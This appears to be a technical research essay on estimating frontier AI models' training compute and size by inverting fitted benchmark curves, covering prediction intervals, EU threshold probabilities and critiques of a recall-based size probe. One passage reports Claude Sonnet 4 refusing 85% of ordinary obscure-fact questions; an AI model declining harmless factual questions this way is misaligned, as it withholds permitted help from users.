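Estimating compute from a fitted curve is what statisticians call calibration, or inverse prediction. *Linear Statistical Calibration* (Muhammad, 1987) illustrates it with an antibiotic. A stronger dose clears a wider circle in an infected medium, and the circle's average diameter rises linearly with the logarithm of the dose. A laboratory fits this line to the circles produced by known doses, then uses it in reverse to find the drug's concentration in a patient. For AI models, training compute corresponds to the dose and the logit of the score to the diameter.

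Eisenhart's *The Interpretation of Certain Regression Methods* (1939) offered the first solution, which was to fit the measurement as a function of the known quantity and invert the line. Statisticians have since argued about whether this gives the best estimate and how uncertain it is. Osborne's *Statistical Calibration* (1991) reviews the subject. The same theory gives a prediction interval for a compute estimate. A 90% interval of "fivefold either way" runs from a fifth of the estimate to five times it, and should contain the true compute for nine new models in ten.

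### Spread divided by slope

Suppose first that the analyst knows the curve exactly. With x for log10 C, a model's score follows

logit(s) = b(x − m) + ε

where ε is the model's own deviation from the curve and has a standard deviation of σ. The analyst can't see ε, so the inverted estimate is

x̂ = m + logit(s) / b = x + ε / b

The error is therefore ε / b, and its standard deviation is σ / b orders of magnitude. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, the 90% interval is x̂ ± 1.645 σ / b. With σ = 0.4 and b = 1, the interval extends 0.66 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4.5, on each side of the estimate. If the slope were half as steep, the factor would be 21.

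The same rule works for other shapes of curve. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017), a paper on dose-response trials, divides the width of the interval for the response by the local slope of the curve. A sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so a small error in the score changes the compute estimate least there. With b = 1, one percentage point changes the estimate by a factor of 1.1 when the chance-corrected score is 50%, and by a factor of about 1.6 when it is 95%.

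Luck in answering the questions matters more at high scores for the same reason. On a test with 200 questions and no guessing, the standard error is 3.5 points at a score of 50% and only 1.5 points at 95%. The 1.5-point error still shifts the compute estimate more, by a factor of 2.1 compared with 1.4.

Differences between models usually matter much more than luck. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, which gives an estimate of their size. In a normal distribution those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is log10(41) / 2.56 = 0.63 orders of magnitude. The 90% interval is then 1.645 × 0.63 = 1.04 orders of magnitude, or about 11-fold, either way. By the same calculation, the 186-fold gap on MATH Level 5 gives an interval of 29-fold either way.

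These figures depend on the shape of the distribution, because the gap between two percentiles gives little information about the tails. With a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, a 41-fold gap gives a 14-fold interval. The figures also assume that the analyst knows how efficient the developer is. The estimated effects for the ten main developers have a standard deviation of 0.46 orders of magnitude. Combining that with 0.63 gives a roughly 19-fold interval for a model from a major developer of unknown efficiency. This is somewhat too wide, since errors in estimating the developer effects add to their apparent spread.

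### Uncertainty in the curve

In practice the curve comes from a limited number of reference models, so its height and slope are uncertain too. Parker, Vining and colleagues, in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, studied the same problem for instruments on NASA research aircraft. They derived this approximate interval:

x̂ ± t × (σ̂ / b) × √(1 + 1/n + (x̂ − x̄)² / Sxx)

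Here σ̂ is the estimated spread, n is the number of reference models, x̄ is their average log compute, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The 1 under the root stands for the new model's own deviation. The 1/n term allows for error in the height of the curve, and the last term allows for error in its slope, which matters more the further the estimate is from the reference models. The multiplier t replaces 1.645 because σ̂ is an estimate. It is 2.13 for a 90% interval with six reference models.

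The six models in Epoch AI's leave-one-out test have an average log compute of 24.60 and an Sxx of 2.02. The table shows how the interval would grow if they were the only references on a single combined benchmark, assuming σ̂ / b is 0.3 orders of magnitude.

| Sources of uncertainty included | 90% interval, either way |
|---|---|
| The new model's deviation, with the spread known exactly | 3.1× |
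| The same, with the spread estimated from six models | 4.4× |
| Height of the curve as well | 4.9× |
| Slope as well, for an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.5× |
| Slope as well, for an estimate of 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 15× |

The last row is for an estimate as large as Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which is more than ten times the compute of the largest reference model. The 15-fold interval is optimistic because the formula assumes that the curve keeps the same shape beyond that model.

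The formula also assumes that the analyst knows the references' compute exactly. *Homoscedastic controlled calibration model* (2008) discusses calibration when the reference values contain measurement error. Random errors in recorded compute spread the reference models out along the compute axis and flatten the fitted line. Suppose that recorded log compute has a standard deviation of 0.7, including recording errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The fitted slope is then only (0.7² − 0.3²) / 0.7² = 82% of the true one. The analyst would place a model that is really 0.82 orders of magnitude above the average a full order above it, overestimating its compute by a factor of 1.5.

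An error that all the references share is harder to detect. If every recorded compute figure is twice the true one, every estimate doubles, but the scatter around the curve and the calculated interval's width relative to the estimate stay the same.

### When the interval has no upper limit

Inverting the curve means dividing by its slope. If the slope could plausibly be zero, so could the number in the denominator, and the estimate could be almost anything. The statistician E. C. Fieller worked out exact intervals for ratios of this kind. For calibration, the exact interval contains every x that satisfies

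(y − ȳ − b(x − x̄))² ≤ t² σ̂² (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx)

where y is the closed model's logit and ȳ is the references' average logit. The left side measures how far the closed model's score lies from the line at x, and the right side is the largest distance that chance could plausibly explain.

As x moves far from x̄, both sides grow with the square of the distance, the left in proportion to b² and the right in proportion to t²σ̂² / Sxx. If b² is larger, the left side eventually exceeds the right and the interval ends. Otherwise the right side stays larger and arbitrarily large values of x remain plausible. Since σ̂ / √Sxx is the standard error of the slope, the interval is finite only if the slope is more than t standard errors from zero. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) gives the other possible results, which are either two separate ranges that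 each extend to infinity or the entire number line.

An infinite interval is a sensible answer when the data contain no clear trend. In *On the Calculation of the Error of Biological Assays*, written in 1942, Irwin points out that we learn nothing from an assay if the response does not change with the dose. The usual approximate formula still gives finite limits in that case, which Irwin considered extremely misleading. The approximation can fail even when the slope is significant. In one laboratory's test of vitamin E, the slope was 2.74 times its standard error. The approximate 95% limits were 58% and 172% of the result, while the exact limits were 19% and 143%.

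The six-reference example has a similar problem. For an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the approximate interval runs from 5.5 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^26. The exact interval runs from 7.2 × 10^24 to 5.5 × 10^26, or from one-fifth of the estimate to 15 times it. Most of the extra uncertainty is on the upper side because, if the true slope is shallower than the fitted one, reaching a high score takes far more compute.

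In this example, the interval has no upper limit once σ̂ / b exceeds 0.67 orders of magnitude. The spread of 0.63 derived from the 41-fold gap is just below that, but with so few references, the upper limit would still be more than ten orders of magnitude above the estimate, which is too high to be useful.

A larger sample makes the slope more certain. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, the slope is 0.789 with a standard error of 0.192. It is about 4.1 standard errors from zero, so the interval is finite. But Irwin cites a British standard that recommended the exact formula unless the slope was more than 7.75 times its standard error, and by that rule the approximation is unsafe here too.

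Parker and colleagues think a slope near zero is no concern in practice, because a real instrument's errors are tiny compared with its range. They call a device borderline at best if the standard deviation of its errors is 10% of half its range, and they expect inversion to break down at 50%. When they simulated the 50% case with six reference points, the average 95% interval was two to three times as wide as the range of the references. For the six AI models, a spread of 0.3 orders of magnitude is 35% of half the range, and a spread of 0.63 is 73%. Benchmark scores are therefore a much worse instrument than engineers would normally calibrate.

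### Should compute be fitted to score instead?

Fitting log compute as a function of score avoids dividing by an uncertain slope. Some statisticians call this "inverse" regression, while Parker and colleagues call it "reverse" regression and use "inverse" for Eisenhart's method.

The two approaches can give very different estimates. If the reference models are centred on 10^24 FLOP, with R² = 0.5 between score and log compute, a closed model that the inverted curve puts at 10^26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude above their average. Fitting compute to score multiplies that distance by R², giving 0.5 × 2 = 1 order of magnitude, or an estimate of 10^25 FLOP. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the choice of which variable to predict.

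Eisenhart preferred inversion because, as Muhammad quotes him, "the fitting should be done in terms of deviations which actually represent error". In a laboratory, the error is in the responses, because the doses are exact. In 1967 Richard Krutchkoff challenged this preference with a simulation in which regressing dose on response always gave a smaller mean squared error (Rivers and Boone, 2014, *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration*). E. J. Williams replied that mean squared error was an unfair standard. In theory, Eisenhart's estimator has an infinite mean squared error, because the fitted slope is occasionally very close to zero.

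Later work showed that Krutchkoff's advantage was limited to values near the references' average. *A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data* (2015), which infers past climate from ring widths, explains why. Fitting climate to ring width pulls every estimate towards the average of the years with known climate. That reduces the error for ordinary years but increases it for extreme ones, and a frontier AI model is the equivalent of an extreme year.

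Muhammad resolves much of the dispute by showing that both methods are special cases of one formula:

estimate = w × inverted estimate + (1 − w) × μ

w = v / (v + (σ / b)²)

Here μ is the log compute the analyst would have expected before seeing the score, and v is the variance of that expectation. If the analyst has no expectation, v is infinite, w is 1 and the formula gives the inverted estimate. If μ and v are the average and variance of the reference models' log compute, the formula gives the estimate from regressing compute on score.

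Regressing compute on score is therefore right for a closed model that resembles a random draw from the reference population, such as a mid-sized model from a company that only sometimes discloses its compute. Inverting the regression of score on compute is right when the reference population is uninformative about how large the closed model is likely to be. A flagship from OpenAI or Google is closer to this second case, though chip supply and budgets still rule out many compute values.

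An analyst who has such evidence can put it into the formula. Suppose σ / b is 0.7 and the inverted estimate is 10^26 FLOP, as before, but evidence about the developer's hardware suggests log compute of 25.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then w = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.49) = 0.34, and the combined estimate is 25.67, or 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Its 90% interval spans a factor of 4.7 either way, compared with 14 for the inverted estimate alone, and most of this precision comes from the hardware evidence.

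### Why more benchmarks and more references help so little

Averaging ten independent estimates would cut the spread by a factor of √10, or more than two-thirds. But estimates from different benchmarks are far from independent, because an unusually efficient model does better than expected on most of them. If the errors of any two benchmarks have correlation ρ, the average of k benchmarks has a spread of

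(σ / b) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

With ρ = 0.8 and k = 10, the square root is √0.82 = 0.906, so ten benchmarks cut the spread by only about 9%. No number of benchmarks could cut it by more than 11%. The table applies the formula to an interval that is 11-fold with one benchmark.

| Correlation of errors | 3 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | Unlimited benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0× | 2.1× | no error left |
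| 0.5 | 7.0× | 5.9× | 5.4× |
| 0.8 | 9.2× | 8.7× | 8.4× |

Most of the available improvement comes from the first few benchmarks. The value of 0.8 is an assumed correlation between the errors in compute estimates from different benchmarks. Epoch AI's correlations of 0.68 to 0.79 are between the benchmark scores themselves, which rise together partly because larger models do better on everything. An analyst could measure the correlation between errors by holding out each reference model in turn, estimating its compute from each benchmark, and comparing the errors.

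There is also a limit to how much adding reference models can narrow the interval. A huge number of them would determine the curve almost perfectly, but the closed model's own deviation from the curve would remain. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* states that no estimator in problems of this kind converges on the true value as the data grow. In the paper's example, the estimate was no more certain with 100,000 observations than with far fewer.

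### An average error is not an interval

The average error of 2.2-fold in Epoch AI's leave-one-out test can't be compared directly with the 11-fold figure, because an average includes the many small errors, whereas a 90% interval has to be wide enough for all but the largest tenth. If the logarithms of the errors follow a normal distribution, an average factor of 2.2 corresponds to a 90% interval of about 3.8-fold either way.

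Epoch AI's reported range of 1.1 to 5.0 fits this calculation. The range describes the size of the test errors regardless of direction, and 5% of them were larger than fivefold, so an interval of fivefold either way would have covered about 95% of them.

| Basis | 90% interval, either way |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out test, average error of 2.2× | 3.8× |
| 41-fold gap between models, developer's efficiency known | 11× |
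| The same, developer's efficiency unknown | 19× |
| Epoch AI's grade "Confident" | 3× |
| Epoch AI's grade "Likely" | 10× |
| Epoch AI's grade "Speculative" | 31× |

The remaining difference between 3.8 and 11 has several causes. Epoch AI took the median of many benchmarks and kept only efficient reference models from a single year. Mertens and colleagues used one benchmark and a much more varied set of models. Some of their compute figures are also wrong, which makes efficiency look more variable than it is. If random recording errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, removing them would narrow the 11-fold interval to about eightfold.

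The leave-one-out result is probably too optimistic. It rests on only seven errors, four of them for Llama 3 models. If one estimate in ten fell outside some range, seven independent estimates would still all fall inside it 48% of the time, so a test this small can't show that large errors are rare. The estimate for GPT-4.5 was apparently six times too low, an error outside a fivefold interval but within an 11-fold one.

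Epoch AI's staff grade the reliability of a database entry by considering which inputs they had to assume, not by fitting a curve. An entry is "Confident" if the developer reported everything, or if only utilisation is unknown, because utilisation varies too little to matter much. Further ambiguity can make an entry "Likely". An entry is usually "Speculative" if it relies almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs.

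A grade reflects the least certain of three recorded values (compute, number of parameters and size of the training data), so it may understate how certain the compute value is. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative entry, although its 90% interval for the model's compute extends only about a factor of 2.5 in either direction.

For a model without reasoning training, released at about the same time as its references, an interval of roughly tenfold either way is a reasonable default. A fivefold interval requires some reason to think that the developer is about as efficient as the references' developers. For a model that is newer or more heavily post-trained than its references, the estimate is probably too high, so the interval should be wider and centred on a lower value.

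### Is a model above a legal threshold?

An interval can be turned into the probability that a model exceeds a compute threshold such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP. If the log error is normal, the probability is

P = Φ(log10(estimate / threshold) / SD)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SD is the standard deviation of the log error, which is the logarithm of the interval factor divided by 1.645. For Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, log10(3.6) is 0.56. A fivefold interval has an SD of 0.42 and gives a probability of 90%. An 11-fold interval has an SD of 0.63 and gives 81%.

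| Estimate (FLOP) | 5× interval | 11× interval | 31× interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 68% | 63% | 59% |
| 3.6 × 10^25 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5, original estimate) | 97% | 90% | 81% |

An estimate has to exceed the threshold by the whole interval factor for us to be 95% sure that the model is above the threshold. With an 11-fold interval, the estimate must be at least 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and none of Epoch AI's seven purely benchmark-based estimates is that high.

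These probabilities assume that the estimates are right on average. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet is twice as efficient as its references, the best estimate falls to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The probability then drops from 90% to 73% with the fivefold interval and from 81% to 66% with the 11-fold one. A modest bias can therefore lower the probability as much as doubling the width of the interval.

The formula also treats every level of log compute as equally likely before the test. An analyst who thinks most comparable models are below 10^25 FLOP should use Muhammad's formula to combine that expectation with the score, which will give a lower probability.

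A probability of 80% or 90% is enough to help a regulator decide which developers to ask for records. It would be weak grounds for declaring that a company had broken the law, since even at 90%, one in ten such accusations would be false.

### Counting models and measuring growth

Counts of models above a threshold are more reliable than the classification of any one model, because some of the errors cancel. Epoch AI identified 33 models estimated to have used at least 10^25 FLOP. It listed another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out. Some of the 33 are probably below the threshold, and some of the 22 are probably above it.

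Epoch AI estimated the training compute of seven models from benchmark scores alone. Adding up each model's probability of exceeding the threshold gives an expected count of 5.9 with a fivefold interval, or 5.3 with an 11-fold one. Errors shared by all the estimates do not cancel out in this sum. If all seven estimates are twice the true values, the expected count with the 11-fold interval falls to 4.2.

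Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predict that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They take GPT-4o as the largest model released in 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure Epoch AI had imputed from benchmark scores. Relying on that figure probably has little effect on the forecast, because Llama 3.1-405B, also released that year, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by direct calculation. The rest of the forecast relies on growth in total computing capacity and on data from 2017 to 2023.

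Errors in individual compute figures play a small part in Epoch AI's own forecast. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The scenarios differ in how much developers invest in the largest training run, how many notable models come out each year, and how many of those use nearly as much compute as the largest run. The 80% intervals within each scenario cover uncertainty about hardware prices, the length of training runs and how compute is distributed across models. Epoch AI does not list errors in recorded compute among the uncertainties these intervals cover.

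Imputed figures are more dangerous in estimates of growth, because using the same curve to convert every score into compute counts better methods as extra compute. The measured growth rate is then the true rate multiplied by the yearly gain in efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, imputed compute grows 15-fold. Random errors partly average out. With 20 models released evenly over three years and an error of 0.63 orders of magnitude in each, an estimate of fivefold annual growth would have a 90% interval of about 2.7- to 9.3-fold.

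Trends in the largest training run have a further problem, because the highest of several uncertain estimates is likely to have a large upward error. If seven models had all used the same compute, and each estimate had an independent error of 0.63 orders of magnitude, the highest estimate would typically be about seven times too high. Estimates from one curve share some of their error, which reduces this effect, but a record based on an imputed figure still needs to be confirmed with hardware or cost data.

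### Why imputed figures can't show how compute affects scores

An imputed compute figure lies exactly on the curve used to estimate it. Including it in a study of how compute relates to benchmark scores therefore adds a point that perfectly fits an earlier estimate of that relationship.

Suppose an analyst has 50 models with known compute, and compute explains half the variation in the logits of their scores (R² = 0.5). The analyst then adds 50 closed models with a similar range of scores and estimates their compute by inverting the fitted curve. R² for all 100 models rises to 0.75, although the estimates add no information about how compute affects scores. If the analyst had instead estimated the closed models' compute by regressing compute on score, R² would rise to 0.67 and the fitted slope would become a third too steep.

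Inverting a curve hides real efficiency improvements from studies of algorithmic progress, because it gives every closed model the same efficiency as a typical reference model. If methods have become ten times as efficient but half of the recent models have compute figures from an old curve, the average measured gain on a logarithmic scale is half the true one, and the study would report about a threefold improvement.

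Researchers can use the "Training compute estimation method" field in Epoch AI's database to filter out benchmark-based entries, but only if the label stays with the number. Kumar and Manning's paper gives GPT-4o's compute without including how Epoch AI estimated it. That is harmless in a forecast that doesn't use benchmark scores, but a later researcher could copy the figure into a study of how compute affects performance and find a relationship that was built in by the curve used to make the estimate.

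## Would tests of obscure facts give a better estimate?

Testing models on obscure facts can reduce the error from differences in efficiency, because better methods can't easily improve their scores. A small model with good training methods can learn to solve harder mathematics problems, but it can't deduce the year an obscure university opened and must have stored it during training.

A model that stores a great many facts must be large, because storing facts takes parameters. If a university could plausibly have opened in any of 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits (log2 of 500). In experiments, language models could store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 1 billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million such dates, even if it stored nothing else.

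Researchers ask a model a sample of questions about obscure facts, because nobody can count everything it knows. They then invert a fitted curve as before, but this curve relates scores to parameter count instead of compute. They would still have to convert the estimated parameter count into compute.

### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) built a test of this kind with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. One question in the easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, and one in the hardest asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, most of which turned out to be easy. Many of the harder questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Another 345 each named a computer scientist and asked for their research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author linked to their work.

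Six "landmark" models, from a version of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined the tiers. A question belongs in tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. Tier 7 contains questions that no landmark could answer. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores.

The first version, released in April 2026, used 89 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The revised version uses 93, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Its fitted line is

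A = 0.159 log10 N + 0.242

where A is the score and N is the number of parameters in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so log10 N = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67, or 4.7 trillion parameters.

The line fits well, with an R² of 0.910. When Li held out each model in turn, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% interval extends a factor of about 3.2 either way, or from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

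These results exclude some models that refused too many questions or whose post-training had damaged their recall. On a larger set of 100 open-weight models, R² was 0.815. The exclusions make the test easier than the real task, because outsiders can see a closed model refuse but can't easily tell whether post-training has damaged its recall.

The test's main advantage is that scores barely changed over time among models of the same size. Across those 100 models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, the score rose by 0.13 percentage points a month at constant size, with a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.33. Developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at constant size. If a model were one year newer than the reference models, the recall test would overestimate its size by a factor of only about 1.3, or 1.9 at the top of the interval.

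Li presents this as a refutation of the Densing Law, but that law describes performance on ordinary benchmarks, not recall of rare facts.

### How scoring choices changed the answer

Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran the code behind the first version and found that it replaced negative tier scores with zero, a step known as flooring, although the paper said those scores stayed in the average. A model that guessed badly could get a negative score on a hard tier because that version subtracted a point for each wrong answer.

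Small models guess more often when they don't know the answer, so flooring raised their scores the most and flattened the fitted line. With flooring, a score ten points higher meant 4.8 times as many parameters, compared with 2.3 times without it. The difference matters most for closed models that score well above nearly all the references.

Sturgeon and Chan also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Many were about researchers who shared a name with someone else. One was about the highest mountain in Bangladesh, which newer surveys suggest is a different peak from the one in the answer key.

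With both problems fixed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Removing the flooring also made the fit worse, lowering R² from 0.917 to 0.815. Sturgeon and Chan took the large change in the estimate as evidence that the estimates depended too much on choices of method. They did not claim that 1.5 trillion was the true size.

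The author accepted the criticism in his reply. He said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed the work. He then tried several penalties for wrong answers, with and without flooring, and fitted the line either to all the open-weight models or to mixture-of-experts models alone. The table shows some of the results.

| Penalty per wrong answer | Flooring | Reference models | R² | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
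|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No effect | All | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion |
| 0.5 | Yes | All | 0.920 | 8.3 trillion |
| 0.5 | No | All | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion |
| 1 | Yes | All | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion |
| 1 | No | All | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion |
| None | No effect | Mixture-of-experts only | 0.673 | 10.4 trillion |
| 1 | No | Mixture-of-experts only | 0.802 | 2.6 trillion |

(The 9.7 trillion in the first version was for GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on.)

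All of these choices are defensible, yet the highest estimate is more than five times the lowest. The author concluded that it would not be honest to give a single figure and that the test could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised version has no penalty for wrong answers, so tier scores can't be negative and flooring makes no difference. Li also removed 89 faulty questions, which changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5%, a much smaller effect than the scoring rule had.

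### Why a good fit did not settle the matter

A high R² on open-weight models is little help in judging which estimate for a large closed model is right. In the revised paper, scoring without a penalty gives an R² of 0.910 and an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. A penalty of 0.5 without flooring fits almost as well, with an R² of 0.905, but its estimate is less than half as large, at 2.2 trillion.

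R² is high partly because the reference models differ so much in size. Many measures could distinguish a model with 135 million parameters from one with a trillion. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, which are mostly large, R² is only 0.67, although the slope is nearly the same.

Li also counts only two calibration points above a trillion parameters, and the estimates for one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, vary widely with the reasoning setting. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the line gives 2.2 trillion with reasoning on and 181 billion with it off. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, the line gives 1.5 trillion.

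The basic relationship between recall and size survived the re-analysis. So did the original finding of no meaningful change over time, even after Sturgeon and Chan adjusted for developer and model family, removed the reasoning versions and dropped the open-weight landmarks.

Their checks also supported the finding that recall depends more on a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters than on its active ones. In the revised paper, total parameters give an R² of 0.67 and active parameters 0.41. Sturgeon and Chan point out that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because the active counts fall within a narrow range. In the first version, the median held-out error was 1.49-fold using total parameters and 1.69-fold using active ones.

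Elon Musk provided a rare outside check on the estimates when he told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, that is double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which would put each at 3 trillion. The revised estimates are about a third lower, at 2.1 and 2.0 trillion. This is encouraging, although each 90% interval is so wide (roughly 0.6 to 6.5 trillion) that it was likely to include 3 trillion anyway.

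### Other tests of memory

Recall of famous texts may also reveal a model's size. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models short fragments of 37 works, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. He combined the results into one number per model and fitted a curve to 19 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The curve had an R² of 0.95, and its estimate for each held-out model was within a factor of two of the true size.

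The method worked much less well for mixture-of-experts models, so Nikolić reports only a minimum size for them. The minimum was valid for all 16 he tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. He also reports only a minimum for closed models, because they may be mixtures of experts. His minimum for GPT-4.1 is 111 billion parameters, while Li estimates 2.2 trillion. The two figures are compatible, but a minimum this loose is only weak evidence for Li's estimate.

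Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. Quality rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count, with an R² of 0.79 for 16 dense models. The R² fell to 0.71 when mixture-of-experts models were included, using their total parameter counts.

Training also made a large difference. Models of the same size differed by up to 0.23 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Within three of the four model families, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24. A difference in training can therefore look like a tenfold difference in size. Smith and colleagues also found that models recalled more about topics with a larger scholarly literature, which suggests that the choice of training data affects the estimate.

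### Refusals, distillation and neglected facts

A model that declines to answer gets no credit for what it knows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's test, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fitted line, those scores correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in tier 5, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet, so most of the drop probably comes from refusals.

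The famous-text test supports this explanation. Models have little reason to refuse to continue a sentence from *Hamlet*, and this test gives almost the same size for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (572 and 563 billion parameters). The obscure-fact test puts them at 49 billion and about 760 billion.

A penalty for wrong answers partly corrects for refusals, because it lowers the scores of models that guess. It can also change which model looks larger. Without a penalty, the estimates are 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 538 billion for Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty of 1 and flooring, both estimates are 1.2 trillion. Li recommends treating the estimates for models that often refuse as minimum sizes.

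Distillation should distort a recall test less than it does an ordinary benchmark, because a small student model can still store only a limited number of facts. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama 3.3-70B on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The recall test estimates 119 billion parameters for that version and 113 billion for the original. Both estimates are well above the actual 70 billion, but distillation changed the result little. Distillation during pretraining could have a larger effect if the teacher's text repeated rare facts more often than ordinary web pages do.

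Developers can also train a model to store fewer facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they would rely on documents supplied with the question. This training cut a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on LAMA, a test of factual recall, from 34.7% to 3.9%. A recall test would greatly underestimate the size of such a model.

That was a deliberate attempt to suppress recall, but a milder version could arise by accident. A developer who expects users to give a model web search may see little value in teaching it obscure facts, and may fill its training data with mathematics and code instead. The flat time trend suggests that open-weight developers had not gone far in replacing obscure facts this way by June 2026, but closed developers may have.

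### From parameters to compute

Converting a size estimate into compute requires two more numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × total parameters × active share × training tokens

The active share (active parameters divided by total parameters) varies widely among mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of about 1 trillion parameters (3%), and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 uses 47 billion of 300 billion (16%). Recall of obscure facts depends mainly on total parameters, so it gives little information about the active share.

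The number of training tokens is usually secret as well. Llama 3-70B trained on 15 trillion. Kimi K2.5 trained on about 30 trillion, if Epoch AI's compute figure is right and the model has as many active parameters as Kimi K2.

An invented example shows how these unknowns affect the result. Suppose a recall test gives a closed model 1 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2-fold either way. The analyst assumes an active share of 7%, give or take a factor of 2.3, and 20 trillion training tokens, give or take a factor of two. The central estimate is

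6 × 10^12 × 0.07 × (20 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP

If the three errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, we can combine their interval factors by squaring the logarithms, adding them, and taking the square root. Combining all three gives √(0.51² + 0.36² + 0.30²) = 0.69 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4.9.

| What is uncertain | 90% interval, either way | Range (FLOP) |
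|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 3.2× | 2.6 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Active share as well | 4.2× | 2.0 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Training tokens as well | 4.9× | 1.7 × 10^24 to 4.1 × 10^25 |
| All three, using Sturgeon and Chan's 5.7-fold interval for parameters | 7.8× | 1.1 × 10^24 to 6.5 × 10^25 |

Even the narrowest range includes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The table also assumes that the model is a mixture of experts. If it were dense, the central estimate would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 14 times higher. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning.

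Training on more text gives a model more chances to learn rare facts, so a model trained on an unusually large amount of text would look larger than it is. An analyst who assumed a typical number of tokens would then overestimate its parameters and underestimate its tokens. These errors may partly cancel when the analyst multiplies the two numbers to estimate compute.

Applying the same 7% and 20 trillion tokens to real models gives mixed results. The recall-based sizes come from Li's revised test, and the last column compares each estimate with the compute figure beside it.

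| Model | Size from recall | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Compute from other evidence (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 642 billion | 5.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 times too high |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2 times too high |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 2.2 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.9 times too high |
| gpt-oss-120b | 106 billion | 8.9 × 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 5.5 times too low |
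| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 30 times too low |

The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b are much closer than those from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which were 31 and 137 times too high with Llama 3.1-405B as the reference. But the assumed active share and token count suit the DeepSeek and Kimi models particularly well, and all three were available as references for the recall curve, so their small errors are not a fair test of the method.

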